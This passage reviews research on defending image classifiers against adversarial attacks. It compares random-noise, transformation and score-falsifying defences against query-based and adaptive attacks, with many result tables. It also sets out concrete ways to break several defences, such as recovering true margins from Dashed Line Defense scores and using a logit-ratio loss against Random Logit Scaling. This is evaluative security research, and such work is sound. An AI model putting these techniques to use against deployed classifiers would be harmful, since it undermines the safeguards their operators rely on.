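The main comparison covers a WideResNet-28 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, neither of which is a small network. Qin and colleagues used seven score-based attacks, including NES, Bandit, SignHunter and Square. The other three were ZO-signSGD, which resembles NES but uses only the signs of the estimated gradient; SimBA, which tries one direction at a time; and ECO, which searches for the best combination of increases and decreases across blocks of pixels. SimBA had an ℓ2 budget, and the others had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. For each attack, Qin and colleagues chose the μ and the number of draws (1, 5 or 10) that worked best for the attacker.

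The first table shows the percentage of attacks that failed on CIFAR-10, so higher is better for the defender. AT stands for adversarial training without noise.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES | ZO-signSGD | Bandit | SignHunter | Square | SimBA | ECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.60 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| GF | 91.72 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 11.6 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 39.5 | 6.7 |
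| RND | 93.60 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 47.8 | 22.6 | 11.6 | 54.9 | 68.8 |
| RSE | 84.12 | 39.6 | 42.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 33.7 | 53.4 |
| RND-GF | 92.40 | 51.6 | 73.0 | 84.1 | 40.7 | 37.8 | 86.3 | 87.2 |
| AT | 89.48 | 80.7 | 86.2 | 62.3 | 47.6 | 49.9 | 63.5 | 48.4 |
| PNI | 87.20 | 72.5 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 70.8 | 61.2 | 85.7 | 62.3 |
| RND-AT | 87.40 | 84.2 | 92.3 | 89.1 | 73.7 | 73.0 | 91.2 | 91.1 |

The ImageNet table replaces RSE and PNI with Feature Denoising, an adversarially trained network with extra layers that filter its activations.

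| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES | ZO-signSGD | Bandit | SignHunter | Square | SimBA | ECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.90 | 0.0 | 23.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| GF | 74.70 | 3.0 | 34.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| RND | 73.00 | 24.5 | 33.0 | 53.6 | 31.4 | 10.1 | 61.2 | 54.0 |
| RND-GF | 71.15 | 42.1 | 56.3 | 60.3 | 34.8 | 14.6 | 76.2 | 70.2 |
| AT | 61.60 | 72.4 | 81.5 | 41.6 | 28.9 | 15.9 | 65.1 | 20.0 |
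| Feature Denoising | 54.20 | 67.9 | 77.5 | 42.6 | 33.2 | 24.2 | 61.3 | 24.0 |
| RND-AT | 58.15 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 81.0 | 63.2 | 38.6 | 95.3 | 86.5 |

Attacks fail most often against RND-AT in every column of both tables. Noise and adversarial training seem to protect against different attacks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone does well against NES and ZO-signSGD, RND-GF does better against Bandit, SimBA and ECO, and RND-AT is strong against all five.

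RND alone gives uneven protection. ECO failed on 68.8% of CIFAR-10 images, but NES failed on only 5.0%. In a separate test with μ fixed at 0.001, NES failed on 48.4% of images, which fell to 34.2% when the attacker averaged ten draws and had ten times as many queries. The two tests may have used different networks, but the gap between 34.2% and 5.0% is large enough to suggest that choosing a better μ helped NES more than averaging did. The ratio ν/μ therefore matters, as the theory predicts, but the attacker chooses μ.

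### From failure rates to robust accuracy

Qin and colleagues' failure rates must exclude images that the network misclassifies without an attack. On ImageNet, SimBA's failure rate against RND-AT was 95.3%, but the network classified only 58.15% of clean images correctly, and an image that is already misclassified cannot count as a failed attack.

In *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025) later ran Square with the same budget on what appear to be the same adversarially trained ResNet-50 and the same 1,000 ImageNet images. The network withstood the attack on 98 images (9.8%). Multiplying the clean accuracy of 61.60% by the failure rate of 15.9% gives the same percentage.

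The next table converts the rates in this way. For each defence, the last column uses whichever of the seven attacks had the lowest failure rate.

| Dataset | Defence | Robust accuracy under Square | Robust accuracy under the most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | RND | 10.9% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | RND-GF | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | AT | 44.7% | 42.6% |
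| CIFAR-10 | PNI | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | RND-AT | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| ImageNet | RND | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| ImageNet | AT | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet | RND-GF | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| ImageNet | RND-AT | 22.4% | 22.4% |

Under Square, adding noise to the adversarially trained network raises robust accuracy by about 19 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet. The corresponding gains in failure rate are 23.1 and 22.7 points. The figures in the last column would probably fall further if an image had to survive all seven attacks.

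### How fair the comparison is

AT and RND-AT give the clearest comparison in these tables because both use the same trained network. RND and RND-AT differ in noise as well as training. RND uses ν = 0.02 and RND-AT uses ν = 0.05, so part of the gap between them comes from stronger noise rather than adversarial training. Qin and colleagues used the lower setting for RND because an ordinary network loses more clean accuracy at the higher one.

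RND-AT and PNI also differ in training. RND-AT uses a WideResNet-28 from a 2020 study by Sven Gowal and colleagues, chosen because it was more robust than other adversarially trained networks. It may have been trained on extra images. PNI uses an older training method, yet it did better than Gowal's network did without noise in five of the seven columns. The 10-point gap between PNI and RND-AT under Square could therefore come from the training rather than from where the noise is added. Testing weight noise and input noise on equally well-trained networks would settle this.

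The attackers' budget of 0.05 (12.75/255) was also more than three times the 4/255 used to train the ImageNet ResNet-50, which helps explain why the attacks succeeded on so many of its images. Noise might add less protection at 4/255, where fewer attacks would succeed without it.

No attacker in the comparison had the network's weights, and none used a substitute network. Byun and colleagues partly address the lack of substitute networks by testing the Subspace attack, which uses gradients from such networks to guide its queries. They took 250 ImageNet images that an undefended ResNet-50 classified correctly and allowed 20,000 queries per image. The attack fooled the undefended network on all 250.

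| Defence on ResNet-50 | Images still correct after the Subspace attack |
|---|---|
| Noise of 0.01 | 38.8% |
| Adversarial training | 18.4% |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.001 | 36.8% |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.01 | 57.6% |

The combination again did much better than either part. The adversarially trained network misclassified 26% of the images before the attack, so it could have scored at most 74%. However, the substitutes were a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 with no reported adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues found that attacks built on ordinary substitutes transfer poorly to robust networks, so a robust substitute would be a harder test.

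### What averaging recovers

Qin and colleagues separately tested averaging on RND without adversarial training, with ν = 0.02. The table shows failure rates under a limit of 10,000 queries, which was the same for every number of draws.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1 draw | CIFAR-10, 10 draws | ImageNet, 1 draw | ImageNet, 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 48.4% | 44.3% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| ZO-signSGD | 49.3% | 42.1% | 82.5% | 86.1% |
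| Bandit | 69.6% | 54.3% | 60.4% | 49.0% |
| SignHunter | 36.7% | 19.1% | 53.2% | 43.1% |
| Square | 30.1% | 12.1% | 35.3% | 17.1% |
| SimBA | 65.0% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 86.9% |
| ECO | 72.0% | 79.3% | 66.6% | 69.2% |

For ECO, and for NES and ZO-signSGD on ImageNet, having only a tenth as many steps did more harm than the clearer answers did good. Square gained the most in relative terms. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.9% to 87.9%, which cut its failure rate by more than half.

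Qin and colleagues describe the benefit of averaging as limited, partly because each extra draw helped less than the one before. Going from one draw to five lowered Square's failure rate by 13.9 points, and going from five to ten lowered it by another 4.1. But averaging always has diminishing returns. Five draws remove 55% of the noise and ten remove 68%, so the slowdown isn't evidence that averaging eventually stops working.

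The main results include the limit that grows with the number of draws only for NES and ZO-signSGD. With μ at 0.001, the noise in these attacks was about 28 times as large as the signal, and ten draws would still leave it about nine times as large, yet both attacks improved. Square with a growing limit would have been a better test.

Ali and colleagues ran that test on adversarially trained networks. Square took 10,000 steps with 10 or 50 draws per step, or up to 500,000 queries in total. On the WideResNet-28-10 from Gowal's study, noise raised robust accuracy from 48.3% to 58.6% under 50 draws, roughly half the 19-point gain in the earlier comparison. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the gain with 10 draws was 8 points instead of 13. The defended networks in these tests also combined 10 or 50 noisy passes for each final decision, which should have made them harder to fool. Averaging with enough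 queries thus seems to remove much of the benefit of noise, but not all of it.

### Random crops and rotations instead of noise

Ali and colleagues tried to improve on RND with two random changes to the image. The first crops the image at random, keeping at least about 80% of it, and enlarges it to the original size. The second rotates the image by a random angle of up to 10 degrees either way. Both move the attacker's changes to new positions, whereas noise leaves them in place. The table gives robust accuracy under Square with an ℓ∞ budget of 12.75/255. Every network had adversarial training, so the RND column shows RND-AT.

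| Network and dataset | Attacker's draws | No added randomness | RND | Crop and resize | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32.2% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 48.3% | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 36.1% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 49.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10 | 9.8% | 18.1% | 27.5% | 25.6% |
| PreActResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 10 | 8.6% | 14.8% | 16.4% | 15.6% |

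Cropping and rotation did at least as well as noise on all five networks. The largest difference was on ImageNet, where cropping beat RND by 9.4 points. On Tiny ImageNet, cropping protected 8 more images out of 500 than RND did, which is too few to show a real difference.

Crops and rotations may have had two advantages over RND. First, the networks had seen random crops, rotations or both during training, but Ali and colleagues do not mention training with Gaussian noise. Fine-tuning as in RND-GF would have given RND a similar advantage. Second, they combined the passes by voting for crops and rotations but by adding logits for RND. An attacker who averages scores optimises almost exactly what the RND network uses to decide, whereas a vote is a less direct target. Ali and colleagues report that voting worked better than adding logits for their own transformations.

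The fixed versions of these transformations gave no protection. A constant rotation of 10 degrees lowered the ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 36.1% to 26.6%, and a constant crop to 80% lowered it to 32.3%. The attacker can adapt to a fixed change, so cutting away or moving part of the attack is not enough.

Ali and colleagues conclude that RND is much more vulnerable to 50 draws than to 10, while crops and rotations are not. Their main tests do not show this directly, because they used 10 draws on some networks and 50 on others. Rotation's lead over RND grew from 0.9 points on the ResNet-50 to 4.6 on the WideResNet-28-10, but the change of network could have caused the increase.

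Noise did better than random resizing and padding in an earlier test with weaker attackers. Byun and colleagues ran six attacks, without averaging, on an ordinary ResNet-50 for ImageNet. After 20,000 queries, the attacks had succeeded on an average of 10.0% of images with noise of 0.01 and 22.5% with random resizing and padding. When Ali and colleagues tested similar random padding on 200 images with an adversarially trained network and ten draws, padding did better, with 28.0% robust accuracy compared with 18.5% for noise. Noise may work best when the attacker does not expect it.

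### RND-AT on a small network

The ResNet-18 that Ali and colleagues tested falls within the limit for small networks, and the PreActResNet-18 is a variant of similar size. The ResNet-18 was trained with TRADES at a budget of 8/255. Ali and colleagues tested it with 50 combined passes and also with a single pass per decision, which is how Qin and colleagues meant RND to work. The attacker averaged 50 draws in both cases.

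| Defence on the ResNet-18 | Clean, 50 passes | Under Square, 50 passes | Clean, 1 pass | Under Square, 1 pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 82.7% | 36.1% | 82.7% | 36.1% |
| With RND | 80.9% | 46.1% | 81.5% | 37.4% |
| With crop and resize | 81.6% | 48.4% | 80.2% | 26.4% |
| With rotation | 82.2% | 49.8% | 79.4% | 39.0% |

With one pass, RND-AT beats adversarial training alone by only 1.3 points, or 13 images out of 1,000. Random cropping makes the network almost 10 points worse. This is partly because the testers checked for success at every step and counted an image as lost after one wrong answer. A network that classifies the finished image only once would probably do better.

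Combining 50 passes raises the gain from noise to 10 points, but few phones or cameras are fast enough for this. A MobileNetV2 that needs 75 milliseconds per pass would take almost four seconds per image. If the device returned averaged scores, the attacker would not have to average repeated queries, and Square would need 10,000 queries instead of 500,000, though either attack would take about ten hours on that phone.

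RND-AT has even less support on networks smaller than ResNet-18. No published test appears to cover ResNet-20, MobileNetV2 or EfficientNetB0. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) tested RND and adversarial training on a network with three convolutional blocks, but only separately.

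## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

The comparison of RND-AT with its rivals used the same general-purpose attacks on every defence. An adaptive attacker changes the loss, the gradients or the search to suit the defence. Räber and colleagues put JPEG compression in front of a ResNet50 and attacked it with PGD at a budget of 4/255. The network still classified 65.68% of ImageNet images correctly when the attacker ignored the compression, but only 0.26% when the attacker computed gradients through a smooth version of JPEG and took 400 steps.

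Many published defences have failed in this way. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partly. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke another thirteen, even though their designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. These results show that a designer's own adaptive test is weak evidence that a defence works, but they do not give a failure rate for defences in general, because neither group picked its defences at random.

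### Warning signs of gradient masking

Parametric Noise Injection passed the five-point checklist of Athalye and colleagues and still lost its advantage under EOT, so a tester needs more direct checks. Räber and colleagues' tests of learned codecs provide several. Hyperprior is trained for low distortion, and CRDR has adjustable realism. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet50 behind each codec at 4/255. The attacks took ten steps except in the last row, which covers 5,000 images.

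| Attack | JPEG | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.30% | 78.73% | 61.72% |
| PGD that ignores the codec | 65.68% | 48.76% | 59.80% |
| PGD with gradients through the codec | 8.72% | 78.84% | 35.88% |
| BPDA, treating the codec as if it changed nothing | 18.70% | 10.94% | 56.36% |
| BPDA with a network trained to imitate the codec | 5.19% | 0.98% | 47.62% |
| PGD with gradients through the codec, 400 steps | 0.26% | 78.92% | 19.22% |

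Hyperprior shows clear gradient masking. An attacker who ignored Hyperprior did far more damage than one who used its gradients. When Räber and colleagues replaced those gradients with random noise, accuracy after 400 steps barely changed, at 79.22%. Accuracy was still 77.84% when they raised the budget to 16/255, although a larger budget should make an attack much easier. When an imitation network supplied the gradients, almost all of the apparent robustness disappeared.

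Accuracy that keeps falling as the attack takes more steps is a milder sign, because it may mean only that the first attack was too short. The accuracy of the high-realism version of CRDR fell from 36.10% at 10 steps to 23.30% at 50, 20.84% at 100 and 19.22% at 400. A tester who stopped at 10 steps would have reported nearly twice the accuracy measured at 400.

### A procedure for an adaptive test

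These results, together with the re-evaluations described below, suggest the following procedure:

1. Write down everything the device does between receiving an image and returning an answer, including any vote or rejection rule. Assume that the attacker knows all of it except the random numbers.
2. Attack the whole chain, using exact gradients wherever they exist. Where a step has none, try both a trained imitation and the assumption that the step changes nothing.
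3. If the defence is random, average over draws. Keep increasing the draws and the steps until accuracy stops falling.
4. Choose a loss that matches how the defence reaches its decision, and ask whether the attacker can calculate away what the defence adds.
5. Check the attack itself. Random gradients should do much worse than the real ones, and a very large budget should bring accuracy close to zero.
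6. Run the query and transfer attacks of the fixed suite as well.
7. Give the defence to someone who would like to break it.

The fourth step takes the most thought, because it differs for each defence.

### The re-evaluation of Barrage of Random Transforms

In 2019, Edward Raff and colleagues published Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defence that applies randomly chosen transformations to each image in random order, including blurs, noise, colour changes, crops and JPEG compression. They reported 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training on ImageNet. They had tested BaRT with EOT and BPDA, so their evaluation nominally included an adaptive attacker.

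Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that BPDA was the weak point in attacks on BaRT. They rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it using PGD with EOT, 40 steps and a budget of 16/255, changing only the source of the gradients between attacks.

| Gradients used | Full BaRT | BaRT with differentiable transformations only |
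|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Trained imitations of most transformations | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Every transformation treated as if it changed nothing | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where possible, imitations elsewhere | 25.24% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.06% |

Attacks that used the trained imitations did worse than attacks that did not model the transformations at all. One reason is that each imitation was a small convolutional network in which an output pixel could depend only on input pixels up to 11 places away, while a random crop can move part of a 224 × 224 picture much further. The networks had also trained on untouched images, but during an attack they received images that earlier transformations had altered. Finally, the attack multiplies the gradients of all the transformations in the chain, so one bad imitation can make the whole product inaccurate.

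Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the strongest defence of this kind. They used only differentiable transformations and tuned the transformations' strength and frequency by Bayesian optimisation, an automated search guided by earlier trials. They also designed a new attack with a different loss and optimiser from the usual EOT attack.

| Attack on the tuned defence | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
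|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| Usual EOT attack | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| Standard AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| New attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

On Imagenette, the new attack cut accuracy by 83 percentage points, while the usual EOT attack cut it by 18 (19 in the paper's abstract). Averaging over draws was therefore not an adequate test by itself. On CIFAR-10, where the images are much smaller, the usual attack came within four points of the new one.

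AutoAttack was the weakest attack on both datasets, even with EOT added. On the tuned CIFAR-10 defence, AutoAttack left accuracy more than 31 points higher than the new attack did. This matters for Random Projection Filters and CTRW, the random-weight defences for ResNet-18, because their main results are AutoAttack scores.

The paper next tests training the transformed network on adversarial examples from the new attack, but it describes the outcome inconsistently. Its abstract reports a large gain in robustness, while its introduction calls the combination ineffective because the attack used in training was still too weak to produce useful examples. The introduction adds that the results on CIFAR-10 were more promising but still worse than those of ordinary adversarial training. A large gain over a defence with 6% or 30% robust accuracy can still leave a developer better off without the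 random transformations.

### Randomness and invariance

Random defences can sometimes be broken without EOT. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues re-attacked five random defences that Athalye's and Tramèr's groups had broken with EOT, this time without using it. Success rates ranged from 96.1% to 100%. Against random resizing and padding, the attack succeeded on every image after 200 gradient computations, compared with 30,000 in the original attack. Against the input transformations of Guo and colleagues, it succeeded on 99% of images after 1,000.

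PGD could do this because it already averages over draws, provided its steps are small. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 0.1/255, moving a pixel value from one edge of the budget to the other takes 160 steps, so the final value reflects many draws. With larger steps, as in the 100-step PGD test of Parametric Noise Injection, the final value reflects only a few.

Defences with more randomness are harder to attack in this way, but they also damage clean accuracy, and designers usually repair the damage by training the network on transformed images. Gao and colleagues argue that this repair removes the protection. A network is invariant to a transformation t if it gives the same answer with and without it:

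F(t(x)) = F(x) for every image x and every random draw

If the invariance is exact, attacking the defended network is the same as attacking the undefended one. Between the two extremes, they argue, every gain in invariance reduces robustness.

They prove this for a simple case in which an image is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier classifies x by its sign alone. The defence adds random noise with mean 1 and variance σ². Retraining moves the boundary to allow for the shift, and a vote over many draws then removes the effect of the noise. The table gives their formulas' results for an attack budget of 0.5 and σ = 1, values chosen here for illustration.

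| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack failure rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise and retraining | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retraining and a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the attack failure rate, which falls as they predict when the network gets used to the noise. But robust accuracy, which counts every image, rises. The noise never helped in this example, and it raised the failure rate only by making the classifier misclassify, before any attack, some images that an attack would have fooled it on anyway. The theorem therefore depends partly on the choice of score. Gao and colleagues also report evidence that does not depend on this simple case. In their experiments, robustness dropped when they fine-tuned networks on transformed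 images.

The argument seems to count against RND-GF, which fine-tunes a network on Gaussian noise, and RND-AT, whose adversarially trained network tolerates noise well. If it applied directly, noise should help these networks less than it helps an ordinary one. In Qin and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, noise helped them more. Under the Square attack, it added about 9 points of robust accuracy to the ordinary network, 29 to the fine-tuned one and 19 to the adversarially trained one. But the ordinary network had weaker noise than the other two, so these figures are inconclusive.

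There is also reason to expect Gaussian noise to behave differently from rotations or crops against a query attacker. A network can be unaffected by rotations and still react strongly to small changes in pixel values. But Gaussian noise and the attacker's test steps are both small changes in pixel values, so a network that reacts less to the noise also reacts less to the steps. The ratio of noise to signal therefore stays about the same.

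A white-box attacker does not depend on that ratio, because a gradient is useful however small it is. If an adversarially trained network gives nearly the same answers with and without noise, a change that fools it without noise will usually fool it with noise too. The noise lowered the clean accuracy of RND-AT's network by only about two points on CIFAR-10, which suggests that its answers change little. RND-AT is therefore probably little more robust than its adversarially trained network alone once the attacker has the weights. An experimenter could test this by using EOT to attack one small adversarially trained network, such as a ResNet-18, at several noise strengths. Testing the invariance argument as well would require attacking an ordinary and a fine-tuned copy at the same strengths.

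### Defences that falsify the scores

Some defences leave the image and the network alone and change only the scores that the attacker sees. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2022, replaces the true margin L with a false one. Its linear version uses

shown margin = 2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down and τ is the length of an interval, normally 6. A true margin of 5 appears as 1, and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. The attacker has made progress, but the score suggests the opposite. The predicted class never changes, so the defence costs no clean accuracy.

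An attacker who knows this can look for changes that raise the shown margin. AAA's designers learned of the problem from a reviewer and added AAA-sine, in which the shown margin rises and falls in waves. In February 2026, Fu and colleagues published an attack on AAA-sine. It alternates between lowering and raising the margin, switching whenever it stops making progress. They added this and two other tactics to Square and tested them on RegNet-Y 1.6GF, an ordinarily trained network that counts as small, with about 11 million parameters. The table shows accuracy on images that the undefended network classifies correctly.

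| Tactic | No defence | RND, 0.01 | RND, 0.02 | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Square | 3.1% | 49.8% | 53.8% | 61.7% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 6.9% | 57.6% | 58.2% | 41.5% | 17.5% | 77.7% |
| Sometimes accept a worse candidate | 32.4% | 56.7% | 56.3% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| The same, but less often as the attack goes on | 61.5% | 62.5% | 58.4% | 62.6% | 68.5% | 66.3% |

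AAA-linear went from the best score in the table to one of the worst. Dashtbani and colleagues found the same weakness in AAA-sine using a nearly identical method they call the Pendulum attack. On a ResNet-18, this method raised Square's success rate from 45.80% to 81.42%.

RND's accuracy hardly changed in this test and was lowest under the standard attack. But reversing direction and accepting worse candidates do not counter random noise, and none of the four tactics averages over random draws. The RND columns therefore do not show how RND performs against an attacker who knows about it.

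Dashtbani and colleagues did test averaging, on an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Their own defence, Random Logit Scaling (RLS), multiplies all the logits by a new random factor for every query. The table gives the success rate of the Square attack, measured on 1,000 images for the 25-draw results and 2,000 for the others.

| Defence | 1 draw | 10 draws | 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise of 0.01 | 56.76% | 82.70% | 96.97% |
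| Input noise of 0.02 | 57.01% | 74.17% | 94.94% |
| RLS, factor from 0.5 to 10 | 40.48% | 55.48% | 62.45% |
| RLS, factor from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.34% | 42.53% | 75.73% |

With ten draws, the attack succeeded against input noise almost 80% of the time on average. Part of that rise came from extra queries, since ten draws used ten times as many as one. When ordinary Square was given 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 86.39% of images with noise of 0.01, slightly more than with averaging. The 25-draw figures are better evidence that averaging works. With 100 draws, success against the weaker noise fell back to 83.69%, probably because the paper's limit of 10,000 queries left only 100 steps. All of these results are for RND on an ordinary network, so they are not direct evidence about RND-AT.

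### An attack adaptive to one defence may be useless against another

The Dashed Line Defense (DLD), by Fu and colleagues, was designed to resist reversal. It divides the margin into intervals, like AAA, but jumps back and forth between two rules within each one. With their settings, a true margin L between 0 and 6 appears as either

1.8 + 0.7 · L or 1.8 − 0.3 · L

A lower shown margin means progress under the first rule and the reverse under the second. An attacker who accepts a candidate under the second rule tends to get stuck there, because real improvements now look worse. Fu and colleagues prove that if each candidate changes the scores only slightly, the standard attack is very unlikely to escape from an interval, even with unlimited queries.

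They treat DLD's lowest accuracy, 66.3%, as its worst case, but that figure comes from a tactic so weak that the undefended network kept 61.5% against it. The two formulas allow a much better attack. The first always gives at least 1.8 and the second never gives more than 1.8, so an attacker can tell from the shown margin which formula produced it. For example, a shown margin of 2.5 must come from the first, which gives L = 0.7/0.7 = 1, and a shown margin of 1.5 must come from the second, which gives L = 0.3/0.3 = 1. The same calculation works in every interval after subtracting a multiple of 6. An attacker who knows the settings and receives the scores with enough decimal places can recover the true margin from each answer and run Square as if DLD were absent. None of the four tactics does this. A defender could keep the settings secret, but the jumps in the shown margins would probably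 help an attacker estimate them.

RLS has a similar weakness, which an attacker can exploit better with a ratio of logit gaps than by averaging. Suppose the three highest logits are 6, 4 and 1. The margin between first and second place is 2, the gap between first and third is 5, and the ratio of the two is 0.4. If RLS multiplies every logit by 3, the margin becomes 6 and the gap becomes 15, so the ratio is still 0.4. The ratio reaches zero exactly when the margin does, so an attacker can minimise the ratio instead, and the random factor has no effect. AutoAttack's targeted attack already uses a loss of this kind. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker receives the scaled logits and knows how the defence works. Such an attacker could use this ratio, yet their adaptive test of RLS relies on averaging. A service that returned rounded probabilities would reveal less, since a large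 factor can turn them into zeros and ones.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) directly compares borrowed attacks. It runs Square with EOT and with the Pendulum method on a large vision transformer, using up to 1,000 queries per image.

| Defence | Success with EOT | Success with Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.94% | 40.53% |
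| RLS | 36.19% | 23.55% |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | 24.04% | 30.12% |

Each established defence did worse against the attack designed for its own mechanism. AAA is deterministic, so it gives the same answer every time a query is repeated, and nine of EOT's ten queries are wasted. RLS has no waves to escape, so reversing direction only moves the attacker away from the boundary.

The third defence is Javeri and colleagues' own. It alters the class probabilities so that the gradient they imply points away from the true one. Its worst-case attack success rate is the lowest in the table, but neither attack was designed for it. In the same paper, ordinary Square succeeded against it on 33.83% of images, more than either supposedly adaptive version. In a test on CIFAR-10 images, the false gradient was typically only 25 to 28 degrees from the true one. A small step 28 degrees off still makes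 88% of the progress of an equal step along the true gradient, so the defence may slow an attacker less than the attack success rates suggest.

### Defences that have proved harder to attack

Realistic learned compression is the strongest example of an input transformation defence. At 4/255, the high-realism version of CRDR kept 19.22% accuracy after 400 steps of PGD, compared with 7.68% for its low-realism version and 0.26% for JPEG. Exact gradients worked better than BPDA against the high-realism version, as expected if the gradients are informative. Räber and colleagues also tried an attack using gradients from the same codec at other realism settings, which lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point at ten steps.

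They conclude that realism itself makes the codec robust. However, some masking remains. The standard deviation of the loss around attacked images was about six times as large with the high-realism codec (0.32) as with the classifier alone (0.05). Realism did not increase this variation, so it probably accounts for the high-realism codec's lead over the low-realism version. But the rough loss surface means that a better attack might push accuracy below 19%. At 8/255, accuracy was only 6.46%.

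These tests deserve more trust than most. The researchers attacked codecs that other people had built. They also re-examined repeated compression, a defence from their own earlier paper, and found that its robustness came largely from gradient masking.

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) places several small learned filters in front of an unchanged classifier and trains them so that gradients computed through different filters point in unrelated directions. An attack made for one filter should then fail on the others. Each filter has two small convolutional layers, so four of them add only about 3,500 parameters. A phone could easily run one filter, which needs about 43 million multiplications on a 224 × 224 image, or 11% of EfficientNetB0's computation.

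They measure agreement between filters i and j by the squared cosine similarity of the two gradients, and argue that a transferred attack's success is at most proportional to this measure. Squaring makes the claim look stronger than their reasoning allows. For a small change, the effect on the second filter is proportional to the cosine itself, so with a cosine of 0.3 the attack keeps 30% of its effect, not the 9% that squaring gives.

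An attacker who knows the defence would not rely on a single filter. With four filters, the attacker can compute all four gradients and average them exactly. Even if the gradients are orthogonal and equally long, their average has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each, so one change still makes progress against all four filters, at half the speed of a change aimed at one filter alone.

Guesmi and Shafique report that a ResNet-v2-50 defended by DRIFT reaches 74.30% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, but the attacker in that test did not know about the filters. They also claim better results than adversarial training and diffusion purifiers against attackers who use EOT and BPDA. All of this evidence comes from DRIFT's designers. BaRT's designers also used EOT and BPDA, and three years passed before Sitawarin and colleagues showed why their test was too weak. DRIFT needs a similar outside test,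 preferably by someone who attacks all the filters at once with many small steps.

### How adversarial training has held up

Adversarial training has lost far less accuracy under stronger attacks than the defences above. The ResNet-18 that Li, Liu and colleagues trained with the basic loop had an accuracy of 51.53% under 20-step PGD and 48.04% under AutoAttack. Its output is deterministic and its gradients are exact, so standard white-box attacks work on it without being adapted, and an attacker gains little from knowing how it was trained.

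The comparison with realistic compression shows why the length of an attack matters. Under ten-step PGD at 4/255, Räber and colleagues list accuracies of 33.20% and 28.04% for two adversarially trained ImageNet networks and 35.88% for the codec CRDR, so CRDR appeared to be ahead. With 400 steps, its accuracy fell to 19.22%. In RobustBlack, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, much smaller than the ResNet50 used with the codec, has 25.32% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. The attacks and image samples differ, but a small adversarially trained network with no codec probably does better here than a larger network with the best codec.

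Räber and colleagues placed the codec CRDR in front of 11 of the top robust networks on RobustBench, and it lowered the accuracy of every one. Adversarial training had presumably not prepared the networks for the changes the codec makes.

Adversarial training can still fail against types of input change it did not cover. For example, ℓ2 attacks have fooled networks trained against ℓ∞ changes. Rounding an adversarially trained network's weights and activations to 8 bits, or adding noise, also creates a new defence, so the developer needs to test the modified network rather than rely on the original score.
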